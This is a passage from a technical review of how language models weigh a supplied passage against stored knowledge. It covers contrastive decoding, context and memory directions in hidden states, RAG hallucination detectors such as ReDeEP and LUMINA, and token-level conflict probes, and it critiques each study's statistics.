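| is | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| , (comma) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Italy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The runs disagree sharply at "Rome" and hardly at all afterward. "Italy" is probable in the second run because it follows "Rome", a pattern any model trained on ordinary text would have learned. By this measure the conflict lasts only one token, the fifth, but the weights have not changed, and the same model would still answer "Paris" if asked the question again without the passage.

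The run without the passage can receive the context answer only through the tokens already generated. The run with the passage receives the same tokens, but can also attend to the passage and to earlier answer columns that attended to it. The divergence between the runs at a given step therefore measures what the passage adds beyond those tokens. If the divergence falls, the model may have stopped using the passage, or the generated text may now supply the information the passage used to supply.

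The divergence may not stay low. If the sentence continues "near the", the passage may name a landmark that the run without the passage would not predict, and the divergence rises again without any new contradiction. It would also rise if the run without the passage began to correct the earlier answer back to Paris. A rise or fall in divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the strength of stored knowledge has changed.

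The shared text can make contrastive decoding work against an answer that both runs support. At $\tau = 2$, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander" and "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Suppose that after "Alexander" the run with the passage gives "Fleming" 0.90 and stopping 0.10, while the run without it gives 0.99 and 0.01. The log-odds for continuing are 2.20 and 4.60, and the decoder computes

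$$2 \times 2.20 - 4.60 = -0.20$$

The answer stops at "Alexander", although either run alone would almost certainly have continued. Jiang and colleagues attribute the shortened answers to Qwen2.5-7B's strong tendency to stop when it has no passage. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula, which subtracts the token scores of the run without the passage when $\tau$ exceeds 1. A strong tendency to stop in that run would therefore make stopping less likely. A better explanation is that, after "Alexander", the run without the passage gave "Fleming" an even higher probability than the run with the passage did.

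CAD has a related problem at the first token. With the passage, the example model opens with "The" 80 percent of the time and with "Contrary" 20 percent of the time. Without the passage there is nothing to contradict, so the figures might be 99 and 1 percent. With $\alpha = 1$, CAD scores "The" at $0.80^2/0.99 = 0.65$ and "Contrary" at $0.20^2/0.01 = 4$. Although CAD is intended to favour the passage, it makes the opening that rejects the passage about six times as probable as the neutral one. This happens because the ratio measures how much the passage raises a word's probability, and the passage can also raise the probability of words that reject it.

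A decoder of this kind also cannot revise a word it has already generated. If it wrongly generates "Contrary" or "Paris", that word becomes part of the input to both runs, and the contrast between them can adjust only the words that follow. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ability to revisit an earlier choice among the factors that determine how such methods behave.

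A researcher could change the reference run by letting the model write its own answer without the passage. This would keep "Rome" out of the input, but the two texts would soon differ, and the researcher could no longer compare them token by token. The researcher could instead ask the original question again at every step, with neither the passage nor the partial answer. This would confirm that Paris is still the model's stored answer, but the result would be the same every time, so it couldn't show whether that stored knowledge was affecting the sentence in progress.

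## How reliance on each source shifts over a generated explanation

Comparing two runs of a model shows what the passage adds at each token, but not whether stored knowledge is also shaping the sentence. Seeing that requires reading both sources from the hidden states of a single run. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein used their context and memory directions to do this at every token of explanations that models wrote before answering.

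### The explanations and the readings

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and four question sets. In BaseFakepedia and MultihopFakepedia, most passages conflict with the model's stored knowledge, and MultihopFakepedia also requires an extra step of reasoning. StrategyQA and OpenBookQA test unstated reasoning steps and common sense, and their passages more often agree with stored knowledge. In one OpenBookQA example, the passage mentions a café that is popular for lunch and a party where guests bring their own food, and the question is which action saves money. The passage doesn't mention prices, so the model has to rely on stored knowledge about the cost of eating out.

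The prompt asked for an explanation followed by a one-word answer, so the model wrote its reasons before choosing the answer. Islam and colleagues learned the two directions on OpenBookQA, froze them, and applied them to all four datasets. Directions learned on StrategyQA were nearly the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching worked 82 to 87 percent of the time in each of layers 13 to 18. For the answer token, the researchers read the state after layer 18, so the remaining 14 layers could still alter the balance between context and stored knowledge.

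They used all three models to test the directions, but the step-by-step results come from Llama-3.1-8B alone.

### The typical course

In most of these explanations, context has the larger share at the start, and then the two shares become nearly equal, with memory slightly ahead. The shares fluctuate more in longer explanations. Near the final answer, the hidden states align with the context direction when the passage conflicts with stored knowledge, and with the memory direction when the two agree.

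If explanations tend to open by restating the passage, we would expect them to rely more on context than on stored knowledge at first. The requested format may also contribute to this early difference, because every response had to begin with the same punctuation and the label "explanation". If the curves include those tokens, their first few points are weak evidence of reliance on either source.

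The readings at the answer token differ between the question sets in the same way. The context reading was higher on the two Fakepedia sets, and the memory reading was higher on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. When the passage and memory conflict, this result is partly a consequence of the method. The context direction was trained so that a larger value along it makes the context answer more probable, so a high reading just before the model gives that answer mainly confirms that the method works. When the passage and memory agree, both support the same word, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

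### Averages and single explanations

Each point on these curves is an average over many examples at one step, and very different sets of explanations can produce an average near 0.5. If half of the explanations have a memory share of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average is 0.5 although no explanation is balanced. The average could also be 0.5 if every explanation switched back and forth at different times.

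Later points on the curve also average over fewer explanations, because the short ones have ended. If short explanations have a constant memory share of 0.45 and an equal number of long ones have a constant share of 0.55, the average is 0.50 until the short ones end and 0.55 afterward. The curve then shows a shift toward memory even though the share stays constant within each explanation.

The greater fluctuation at late steps could similarly arise because few explanations last that long. If shares at a given step have a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, their average has a standard error of 0.005 with 400 examples and 0.05 with 4. Islam and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to difficult examples, in which the model has to keep reconciling the two sources. Their finding that longer explanations have higher token uncertainty fits this account but doesn't rule out a shortage of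 examples. Measuring the variation within each explanation, and comparing explanations of similar length, would distinguish the two causes.

The curves are therefore good evidence that the average reading changes during generation, and much weaker evidence about the path of any one explanation.

### Hallucinated answers

The same readings may help explain why a model departs from documents it was given. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system finds documents and places them in the prompt. Researchers call a RAG answer hallucinated if it contradicts the documents or adds claims they don't support. RAGTruth is a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported parts.

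On RAGTruth, the memory share averaged 0.54 in hallucinated answers and 0.51 in the others. The answers without hallucinations had a slightly lower average memory reading (2.09) and a slightly higher average context reading (1.94). The difference in memory share is small, and memory was slightly ahead in both groups, although Islam and colleagues describe hallucinated answers as strongly aligned with memory. They also report that the gap between memory and context was wider for hallucinated answers throughout the response.

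These hallucinations may not have been Llama-3.1-8B's own. The paper says that RAGTruth has labels for that model, but *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) lists the earlier Llama3-8B, not Llama-3.1-8B, among the models that generated the answers. If the labels are for Llama3-8B's answers, the readings show how Llama-3.1-8B processes another model's text, including errors it might not have made itself.

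Steering provides more direct evidence. Islam and colleagues regenerated 450 answers while holding one or both readings at about the average for answers without hallucinations, 2.1 for memory and 1.94 for context. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to judge the results. The last column of the table gives p-values recalculated from the counts with Fisher's exact test, the test the paper names. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if steering had no effect.

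| Readings held fixed | Hallucinated answers out of 450 | Reported p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | | |
| Memory at 2.1 | 202 | below 0.0001 | about 0.008 |
| Context at 1.94 | 221 | 0.048 | about 0.16 |
| Both | 193 | below 0.0001 | about 0.001 |

Fisher's test treats the steered and unsteered answers as unrelated groups. Here each steered answer has an unsteered counterpart from the same prompt, so a paired test is more suitable. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the cases in which the verdict changed. If $b$ answers improved and $c$ got worse, the test statistic is approximately

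$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Raising the context reading cut the total by 22. If 73 answers improved and 51 got worse, then $z = 1.98$ and the p-value is 0.048, exactly as reported. Realistic counts can also produce the two smaller p-values, so the reported test may have been a paired test under the wrong name. Readers can't check this because the published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. On the unpaired test, lowering memory still has a clear effect, but raising context might have none.

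Even a clear effect from steering doesn't show that a small excess of memory caused the hallucinations. Steering holds the readings fixed at every token, which removes all their variation, not just the small difference between the two groups. It can also reverse a reading's sign. The averages don't take sign into account, so a token with a context projection of −1.9 counts as typical, yet steering moves it to +1.94. A control that applied equally large changes along two random directions would show how much of the improvement depends on these two directions in particular. Islam and colleagues conclude that the memory direction is neither the only cause of hallucination nor a complete account of it.

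### ReDeEP

In an earlier paper, *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) measured reliance on each source through the part of the network thought to supply it. They scored how attention uses the passage and how much the MLP blocks change the prediction, developing both scores on Llama2-7B with RAGTruth.

For the context score, they took one attention head at a time and found the 10 percent of passage tokens that received the most attention. They averaged the last-layer hidden states of those tokens and compared the result, $e_n^{l,h}$, with the last-layer state of the newest token:

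$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos\big(e_n^{l,h},\, h_n^{L}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the memory score, they applied the logit lens just before and just after an MLP block and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

$$P_n^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h_n^{l-1} + a_n^{l}),\; q(h_n^{l})\big)$$

Here $q$ turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities. ReDeEP adds up the memory scores of selected late MLP blocks $F$, subtracts the context scores of selected heads $A$, and uses the result to predict hallucination:

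$$H_n = \alpha\sum_{l \in F} P_n^{l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_n^{l,h}$$

This score, averaged over all tokens of an answer, separated hallucinated answers from other answers with an AUC of 0.73 for Llama2-7B, 0.82 for Llama2-13B and 0.75 for Llama3-8B.

In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher context score on truthful answers. A difference across so many heads suggests that the score partly measures how closely the answer resembles the passage. An answer with unsupported claims resembles the passage less almost by definition, whatever the heads are doing. The memory score has a similar weakness, because an MLP block that raises Rome from 0.5 to 0.8 gets the same score as one that raises Paris by the same amount.

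Sun, Zang and colleagues also ran two interventions. In one, they substituted random noise for the attention pattern of 32 heads that tend to copy what they attend to. In the other, they multiplied the output of the five MLP blocks most associated with hallucination by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and blocks did. These heads and blocks therefore matter for truthful answers, but multiplying an output by ten is too drastic a change to reveal much about ordinary errors.

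### Attending to the passage and still getting it wrong

A model might hallucinate because it overlooks the relevant sentence, or because it reads the sentence and fails to use it. Sun, Zang and colleagues tested this on hallucinated answers from Llama2-7B. They split the documents into spans, found the span that received the most attention while the model was writing the hallucinated words, and asked GPT-4o whether that span showed the conflict. It did in 77.5 percent of cases. They concluded that the model mostly attends to the right information and then loses it during generation. (Islam and colleagues put the figure at around 65 percent when they cite this result.)

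Islam and colleagues describe the loss as happening over a longer sequence. Their test doesn't show that, because it measured attention during the hallucinated words and didn't compare early and late parts of an answer. If the model was attending to the right span during those words, the information was lost somewhere between attention and the chosen token, in the upper layers of those same columns. The test also lacks a baseline, such as how often the most-attended span is the relevant one when the model answers correctly. Even a head that attends strongly to a span may not pass on the relevant fact.

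The result does count against the simplest account of hallucination, in which the model stops looking at the passage.

### LUMINA

Yeh and colleagues criticised ReDeEP for linking its scores to hallucination without checking that they measure the use of context or memory. The same criticism applies to *SEReDeEP* (2025), which rebuilds the two scores around semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. LUMINA uses different scores and first tests whether they measure the use of context or memory.

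Its context score compares the next-token probabilities given the retrieved documents with those given random documents. The comparison takes account of similarity between words, so a shift from one word to a near-synonym counts for little. Its memory score rests on the idea that a model drawing on stored knowledge settles on its prediction later in the stack. Let $p_l$ be the probability that the logit lens gives the model's top token at layer $l$, $p_L$ its final probability, and $U_l$ the entropy, or spread, of the prediction at that layer:

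$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\,1\}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/U_l}$$

The score is high if the token is still well short of its final probability in late layers.

Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions on four models. They predicted that context use would be higher with documents than without, and higher in summaries than in question answering. They also predicted that memory use would be higher without documents than with them, and higher when turning data into text than when summarising. All four predictions held with p-values below 0.001, but each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make tiny differences statistically significant. If the tokens were split evenly between the two conditions, the weakest result, the difference in context use between summaries and question answering in Mistral-7B, would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The difference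 in context use with and without documents in Llama2-7B would be roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial.

The table gives the AUC for detecting hallucinated answers with LUMINA, ReDeEP and a much simpler measure, the average entropy of the model's output.

| Dataset | Model | Output entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
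| RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HalluRAG | Llama2-7B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG | Llama2-13B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA does best in six of the seven rows, which supports the general link between hallucination and low use of the passage. In some rows, uncertainty alone does nearly as well. LUMINA's memory score also rises with uncertainty, because higher entropy makes the denominator smaller, so a hard question could look like heavy use of memory.

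Another result casts doubt on whether these scores describe the model that wrote the answer. LUMINA also worked when one model scored another model's text, and Llama2-7B detected Llama3-8B's hallucinations at least as well as Llama3-8B did. A model with different weights can't measure how the original model used its stored knowledge. Its scores may instead pick out words that the passage makes no more likely, which is a property of the text that is still useful for detection.

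LUMINA averages its scores over each answer, so it doesn't test whether reliance on the passage falls from token to token. Its context score would tend to fall even if reliance didn't, because both of the runs it compares take the answer so far as input.

### Why the balance might drift

The average shift toward memory in Islam and colleagues' curves has several possible explanations besides a real change in which source the model relies on. Islam and colleagues left the question of what triggers the shift to future work.

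One possible reason for the shift is distance from the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, every later token can attend directly to the passage, but the passage shares that attention with a growing answer. If every token received equal attention, a 100-token passage would get 91 percent of it after 10 answer tokens and 50 percent after 100. Real attention is far from equal, and two findings suggest that distance isn't the main factor. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) reports that models tend to overlook information late in the supplied text, which is the part nearest to the answer. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) studied models that describe images. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the description when the image was cropped to about a third of its area, and also when the prompt included two sentences about the image and asked for other details. Both changes left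 the model less to describe, so it may turn to other sources when it runs out of supported material, regardless of the answer's length.

A change in the mix of words could also produce a drift. Many words in an explanation need neither the passage nor any stored fact. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each token among seven sources, including the passage, the question, the model's earlier output and the MLP blocks. Lu and colleagues point out that a large MLP contribution is normal for "the" or "of" but suspicious for a name. Their hallucination detector therefore groups tokens by part of speech and treats a low contribution from the passage to nouns as a warning sign. If explanations start with names from the passage and continue with connecting words, the average memory share could rise even if the model handles facts the same way throughout.

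Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, found a related pattern by tracing each generated token back to the text that influenced it. Linking words depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while factual words also depended on the distant passage. Hallucinated fragments depended more on the model's own earlier text and less on the passage. They suggest that the model then generates a factual word as if it were a linking word. The generated text is a third influence, which the two-direction method does not measure separately. It may contain facts from the passage, facts from memory or an earlier mistake, so relying on it is not the same as relying on memory.

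Comparing only nouns, or only names, at each step would test this explanation. The researcher would have to align the readings carefully, because the hidden state at "of" in "the centre of" helps determine the city name that comes next.

Difficulty is harder to separate from the rest, since hard questions produce longer explanations, more uncertainty and more errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone is a strong signal of hallucination, because incorrect answers tend to be longer. Length could therefore explain part of the RAGTruth gap. If every answer had a memory share of 0.48 for its first 20 tokens and 0.56 after that, a 40-token answer would average 0.52 and an 80-token answer would average 0.54. The wider gap that Islam and colleagues report throughout hallucinated answers suggests that length doesn't explain everything. Difficulty could still raise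 the memory share from the start.

The mix of words and the changing set of examples seem the most likely of these explanations for much of the drift, because both would produce it without any change in the model's behaviour. Neither would explain why steering reduces hallucination, so the directions may well matter for the answer even if the shape of the average curve does not.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

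Islam and colleagues compared the context and memory readings at the answer token in Llama-3.1-8B with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. The context reading stayed about the same on all four question sets, while the memory reading fell on all but OpenBookQA. The context share rose because of this fall in the memory reading, with no sign that the model took more from the passage.

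The printed chain-of-thought template adds only one sentence to the explanation template, which already asks for reasons before the answer. The added sentence tells the model to analyse step by step. It comes after the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model processes it as the beginning of its own response. An instruction placed before the marker, where instructions usually go, might have a different effect.

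*Lost-in-the-Later* suggests the opposite. It measured how much of the supplied text appeared in open-ended answers in English, Spanish and Danish. Prompting models to reason step by step reduced how much of the context they used, and models trained to reason also used less of it. In both cases, the answers were also shorter and left out more of the supplied information. Both results can be true, because a model may leave out much of a passage and still rely on it for the one word that answers the question.

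## How conflict becomes active and inactive during long reasoning

Islam and colleagues' curves give every token a context share and a memory share, even where context and memory don't conflict. A model reasoning about the Eiffel Tower may write fifty words on its height and its builder before the claim about Rome matters. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) looked for the tokens at which a conflict affects the reasoning.

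They call a conflict objective when the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge. It exists before the model writes anything and stays the same throughout the response. An effective conflict belongs to one generation step and means that the model relies on incompatible facts at that step. If $C^{o}(x)$ marks an objective conflict in prompt $x$ and $C^{e}(t \mid x)$ an effective one at step $t$, then

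$$P\big(C^{e}(t \mid x) = 1 \mid C^{o}(x) = 1\big) < 1$$

The probability is below 1 partly because many words have nothing to do with the disputed fact. Even at a relevant word, either the passage or the stored knowledge may no longer contribute. Paraselli and colleagues found that a passage can weaken recall at the subject's name, which leaves little support for Paris to compete with Rome later.

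Written reasoning also shows that a model does not always deal with a conflict in its prompt. Every prompt in the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues contained a contradiction. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models pointed it out more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, so they sometimes mentioned it while reasoning and then left it out of the justification. Some responses flagged the contradiction and followed the passage anyway. A model that writes nothing about a conflict may still represent it internally, which only the hidden states could reveal.

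### The traces and their labels

Tang and colleagues collected 7,522 reasoning traces from three models that take both images and text as input. R1-Onevision-7B and Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and Llama-3.2V-11B-cot is a version of Llama-3.2-Vision. Each prompt created a conflict between one pair of sources: image and text, image and stored knowledge, or text and stored knowledge (the context-memory conflict).

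For that pair they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The prompt asks the question, lists several false answers as possible reasons, and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge if they are wrong. One question is whether a heart attack is the same thing as a cardiac arrest. In the trace that the paper prints, a model first explained, correctly, that a blocked artery causes a heart attack and that the heart stops beating effectively in a cardiac arrest. It then rejected four of the five false statements but accepted the one that said both refer to inadequate blood flow to the heart, and its final answer was yes.

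GPT-5 divided the traces into about 155,000 short factual claims, around 21 per trace, and labelled each claim as supported or as one of the three types of conflict. The researchers then gave every token its claim's label. The table shows the results for the context-memory prompts.

| Model | Average trace length (tokens) | Conflict spans per trace | Tokens in conflict spans | Traces with any conflict span |
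|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 559 | 7.0 | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct | 303 | 5.4 | 11.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | 239 | 4.0 | 11.3% | 86.4% |

More than one trace in ten has no effective conflict, although the prompt was designed to provoke one. These averages imply that the conflicts that do occur are short, spanning six or seven tokens.

The number of conflict spans does not reliably measure how often a conflict stops and restarts, because the labelling instructions required GPT-5 to extract the shortest possible claims and never merge two. If a model writes "The tower stands in Rome, a short walk from the Colosseum", the two places become two conflict spans, and the words between them count as free of conflict, even though the model may have followed the passage throughout the sentence. Comparing the hidden states in such short gaps with those far from any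 conflict span would show whether the conflict stops in the gaps.

The labels are also narrower than the definition, because GPT-5 was told to mark a context-memory conflict only when a claim followed or accepted something false in the prompt. If the model compares both sources and then writes the truth, that step counts as supported, however strong the internal conflict was. The image-text conflict label is broader and covers any claim that reflects a mismatch between the image and the text. In one trace, a model correctly rejected a description that called a horse-drawn tram a burning electric bus, and the probe still marked 19 tokens as image-text conflict. Conflict rates therefore can't be compared across types.

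The objective conflicts also have a problem, because Tang and colleagues took the correct answers from TruthfulQA's human annotations instead of recording what each model answered unaided, as Kortukov and colleagues did. TruthfulQA deliberately contains questions on which models tend to repeat popular errors. If a model has learned one of these errors, the false list agrees with its stored knowledge, so the prompt contains no context-memory conflict.

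Three people rechecked about 15,000 of GPT-5's labels. Their agreement with each other on the type of conflict was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). This doesn't show how often they disagreed with GPT-5.

### A probe at every token

The probe takes the hidden state of one token at one layer and returns four probabilities, one for no conflict and one for each type:

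$$P(z \mid h_t^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t^{l} + b), \qquad z \in \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$$

Tang and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the traces and tested it on the rest. Because conflict tokens are rare, the team weighted errors on them roughly 8 to 12 times as heavily in training as errors on ordinary tokens.

The probe is unreliable on individual tokens. It correctly classified 88.7 percent of tokens without a conflict but missed 46.6 percent of those with one. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 tokens were in conflict, the probe would correctly flag about 53 and falsely flag about 102. Conflicts between an image and stored knowledge were the hardest to detect, and the probe missed 67.1 percent of their tokens. When tested only on conflict tokens, it identified the type of conflict correctly for 99.4 percent of those with context-memory conflicts.

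Many tokens inside a conflict span are words such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the claim. In the main results, each span's score is therefore the highest score among its tokens. On context-memory conflicts, this raised the AUC from 0.92–0.97 for single tokens to 0.98–0.99 for spans. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10 percent of the other spans, the probe caught 96 to 97 percent of the conflicts.

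Taking the maximum doesn't guarantee an improvement. If errors were independent from token to token, the probe would miss a six-token conflict span with probability $0.466^6$, or 1 percent, but it would falsely flag an ordinary span of the same length with probability $1 - 0.887^6$, or 51 percent. The AUC can rise only because conflict spans have higher peaks than ordinary ones. The span score also requires GPT-5's span boundaries, which exist only after the trace is complete, so it overstates how well the probe would work during generation.

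It is also unclear whether the probe detects a conflict before or after the model generates the conflicting word. Tang and colleagues define the hidden state at step $t$ as a function of the tokens before $t$, which would let the probe detect a conflict before the word is generated. In their decoding method, however, the probe's input is the hidden state after a candidate word has been added. If the training data was built the same way, the probe's input already included the false word.

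A deeper, non-linear probe did about as well overall, and the researchers conclude that conflict is represented linearly. On context-memory spans the non-linear probe did worse, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95. It can represent any boundary that a linear probe can, so the gap probably comes from how it was trained and is weak evidence about the hidden states.

### Pooling over a trace

To identify the type of conflict in a whole trace, Tang and colleagues counted the tokens that the probe assigned to each type and chose the type with the most:

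$$\hat{C} = \arg\max_{k} \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[\hat{z}_t = k]$$

This kind of vote cancels mistakes that vary from token to token. If each of ten flagged tokens independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, at least six will be right 97 percent of the time. Pooling correctly identified every context-memory trace in R1-Onevision and Llama-3.2V.

The probe did worse when an image was involved. In R1-Onevision, it misclassified 25.1 percent of image-text traces as conflicts between the image and stored knowledge. If something about a whole trace misleads the probe, all its votes will be wrong, and adding more votes won't help.

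The perfect score for context-memory traces may reflect the prompt more than the conflict. Over a tenth of these traces have no conflict labels. If the test included them, the probe identified their type from false alarms alone, which it could do only by using a feature present throughout the trace, such as the format of the question.

### Layer 20 and layer 39

In the two 7B models, which have 28 layers, the probes worked best in layers 15 to 22, or 54 to 79 percent of the depth, and less well in the last layers. In Llama-3.2V, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.95 as far up as layer 39. Tang and colleagues used layer 20 for the 7B models and layer 39 for Llama-3.2V, and describe both layers as part of a single mid-to-late stage at about 70 to 80 percent of the depth.

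According to the paper, Llama-3.2V has 40 layers, so layer 39 is 98 percent of the way through the model. The two models that peak at layer 20 share a base model, so the evidence comes from two model families with quite different peaks.

A signal at layer 39 also probably has little influence on the rest of the trace. Only layer 40 can use it at later tokens, so a conflict that persists through the reasoning must also be present in earlier layers or in the generated text. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues could best detect a conflict in Llama-3-8B at 0.41 to 0.44 of the model's depth. This difference may arise because they labelled the prompt, while Tang and colleagues labelled what the model wrote, which should be easier to detect near the output.

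The researchers also counted the attention heads whose outputs were larger than the median. In the 7B models, fewer heads exceeded the median at conflict tokens than at other tokens, with the biggest drop in layers 18 to 22. In Llama-3.2V, more heads exceeded it at conflict tokens, in layers 30 to 39. These changes occur near the layers where the probes do well, but they go in opposite directions, so they aren't evidence of a shared mechanism.

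### Choosing words with the probe

If the probe detects conflict as it arises, a decoder could use it to avoid conflict. In probe-guided decoding, the model proposes its five most probable next tokens. The decoder adds each one to the text in turn, runs the model one step further, and reads the probability of no conflict, $P_w(0)$. It then picks the token $w$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(w) = (1-\alpha)\log p(w) + \alpha P_w(0)$$

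Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6. Suppose Rome has a probability of 0.6 and a no-conflict reading of 0.1, while Paris has 0.3 and 0.9. Rome scores −0.14 and Paris 0.06, so the decoder writes Paris. These scores use the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different formula, which multiplies $p(w)$ by $e^{\alpha P_w(0)}$ and keeps Rome ahead by 0.64 to 0.51. The probe can overturn a lead of up to 4.5 to 1 with the appendix formula and up to 1.8 to 1 with the main-text formula, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one the researchers used.

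They compared it with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. The vector points from the average hidden state of tokens with a conflict to the average for tokens without one. They also tried contrastive decoding against a blank image, which is of no use when the conflict is between text and stored knowledge. The table gives the share of tokens that the probe flagged as conflicts.

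| Model | Conflict | No intervention | Steering | Probe-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | Image and text | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| R1-Onevision-7B | Text and stored knowledge | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | Image and text | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | Text and stored knowledge | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The paper's claimed reduction of up to 80 percent comes from the first row. Ocean-R1 improved from 0.10 to 0.04 on the same type of conflict. An appendix also lists a 67 percent reduction for Llama-3.2V, but none of that model's rows in the main results shows it.

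The 80 percent fall in the conflict rate would be stronger evidence if it had been measured without the probe that guides the decoder. The decoder selects words that score low on this probe, and the conflict rate is the share of high scores on the same probe. The researchers also used the probe's scores to tune the strength of each method. The fall therefore shows that the decoder works as designed, but it doesn't establish that the model relies less on incompatible facts.

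The decoder had only a weak effect on context-memory conflicts, even though it selected for low probe readings. The conflict rate did not fall in R1-Onevision and fell by only one percentage point in Llama-3.2V. Perhaps the decoder acts too late, because once a model has begun a sentence that accepts a false statement, all five candidates may continue it. Or the probe may respond partly to the prompt's format, which no choice of words can change. Tang and colleagues argue that the conflicts became less intense even where they were no rarer, and in Llama-3.2V the probe's average confidence in its alarms did fall from 0.70 to 0.63. The average probability of no conflict improved from 0.82 to 0.87 in Ocean-R1 but worsened from 0.82 to 0.78 in R1-Onevision.

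### Is it easier to steer toward the truth?

In another evaluation, which did not depend on the probe, a language model judge extracted the claims from each response and checked them against the source the researchers wanted the tested model to follow. Pushing the model toward the true source, which in a context-memory conflict was stored knowledge, generally made its responses agree more with that source. With probe-guided decoding, this reduced the number of claims the judge confidently rejected by about 30 percent. Pushing toward the false source usually had little effect or reduced agreement with it. Tang and colleagues infer that models internally rank sources by reliability, and that reinforcing this ranking is easier than reversing it.

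The asymmetry in probe-guided decoding comes from the labels. The context-memory class contains only claims that accept the false text, so avoiding that class always moves the model away from the text. No class marks the opposite error, and the basic method has no setting that would push the model toward the text.

The inference has a second weakness, which also applies to steering. The researchers defined the easy direction by which source was true in their dataset, without first measuring which source each model preferred. They suggest that the result comes from instruction tuning, which teaches models to favour what the user supplies. But in a context-memory conflict the user supplies the false list, so that bias should make the false direction easier.

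Other experiments don't show a general advantage for stored knowledge either. SPARE, for example, steered models toward context more easily than toward stored knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports that changing a small set of attention heads could steer image-and-text models toward either stored knowledge or the image. Which direction is easier seems to depend on the method and the sources involved.

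### Conflict, prompt format or wording

Each type of conflict in this study has its own kind of prompt. Context-memory prompts contain a list of false answers, image-text prompts contain a long misleading description, and prompts that set an image against stored knowledge ask for a four-part response about an artificial picture. A probe could therefore score well at detecting "context-memory conflict" by recognising the list.

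The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well. The AUC compares conflict tokens of one type with all other tokens. If a fraction $w$ of those other tokens comes from traces with the same kind of prompt, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = w\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{other}}$$

A probe that perfectly detected the prompt format and nothing else would have $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{other}} = 1$ and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{same}} = 0.5$, for a total of $1 - w/2$. The table's values of $w$ come from the number and average length of the traces, assuming the test traces have the same mix as the full set.

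| Model | $w$ | AUC from format alone | Reported AUC, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The reported scores are higher in every row, so the probe does detect something that varies within a trace. But if it separated the prompt formats perfectly, an $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{same}}$ of only 0.60 to 0.66 would produce these scores. The true value is higher if the probe sometimes confuses the formats, though its 99.4 percent accuracy on the type of conflict suggests that it rarely confuses them for these prompts.

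Within a trace, the probe could still be detecting wording. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, and a claim that accepts a false statement often repeats it from the prompt, so a probe that detected only this repetition would do well. In the heart-attack trace, the alarms surged when the model began to go through the false statements, even though it was rejecting most of them.

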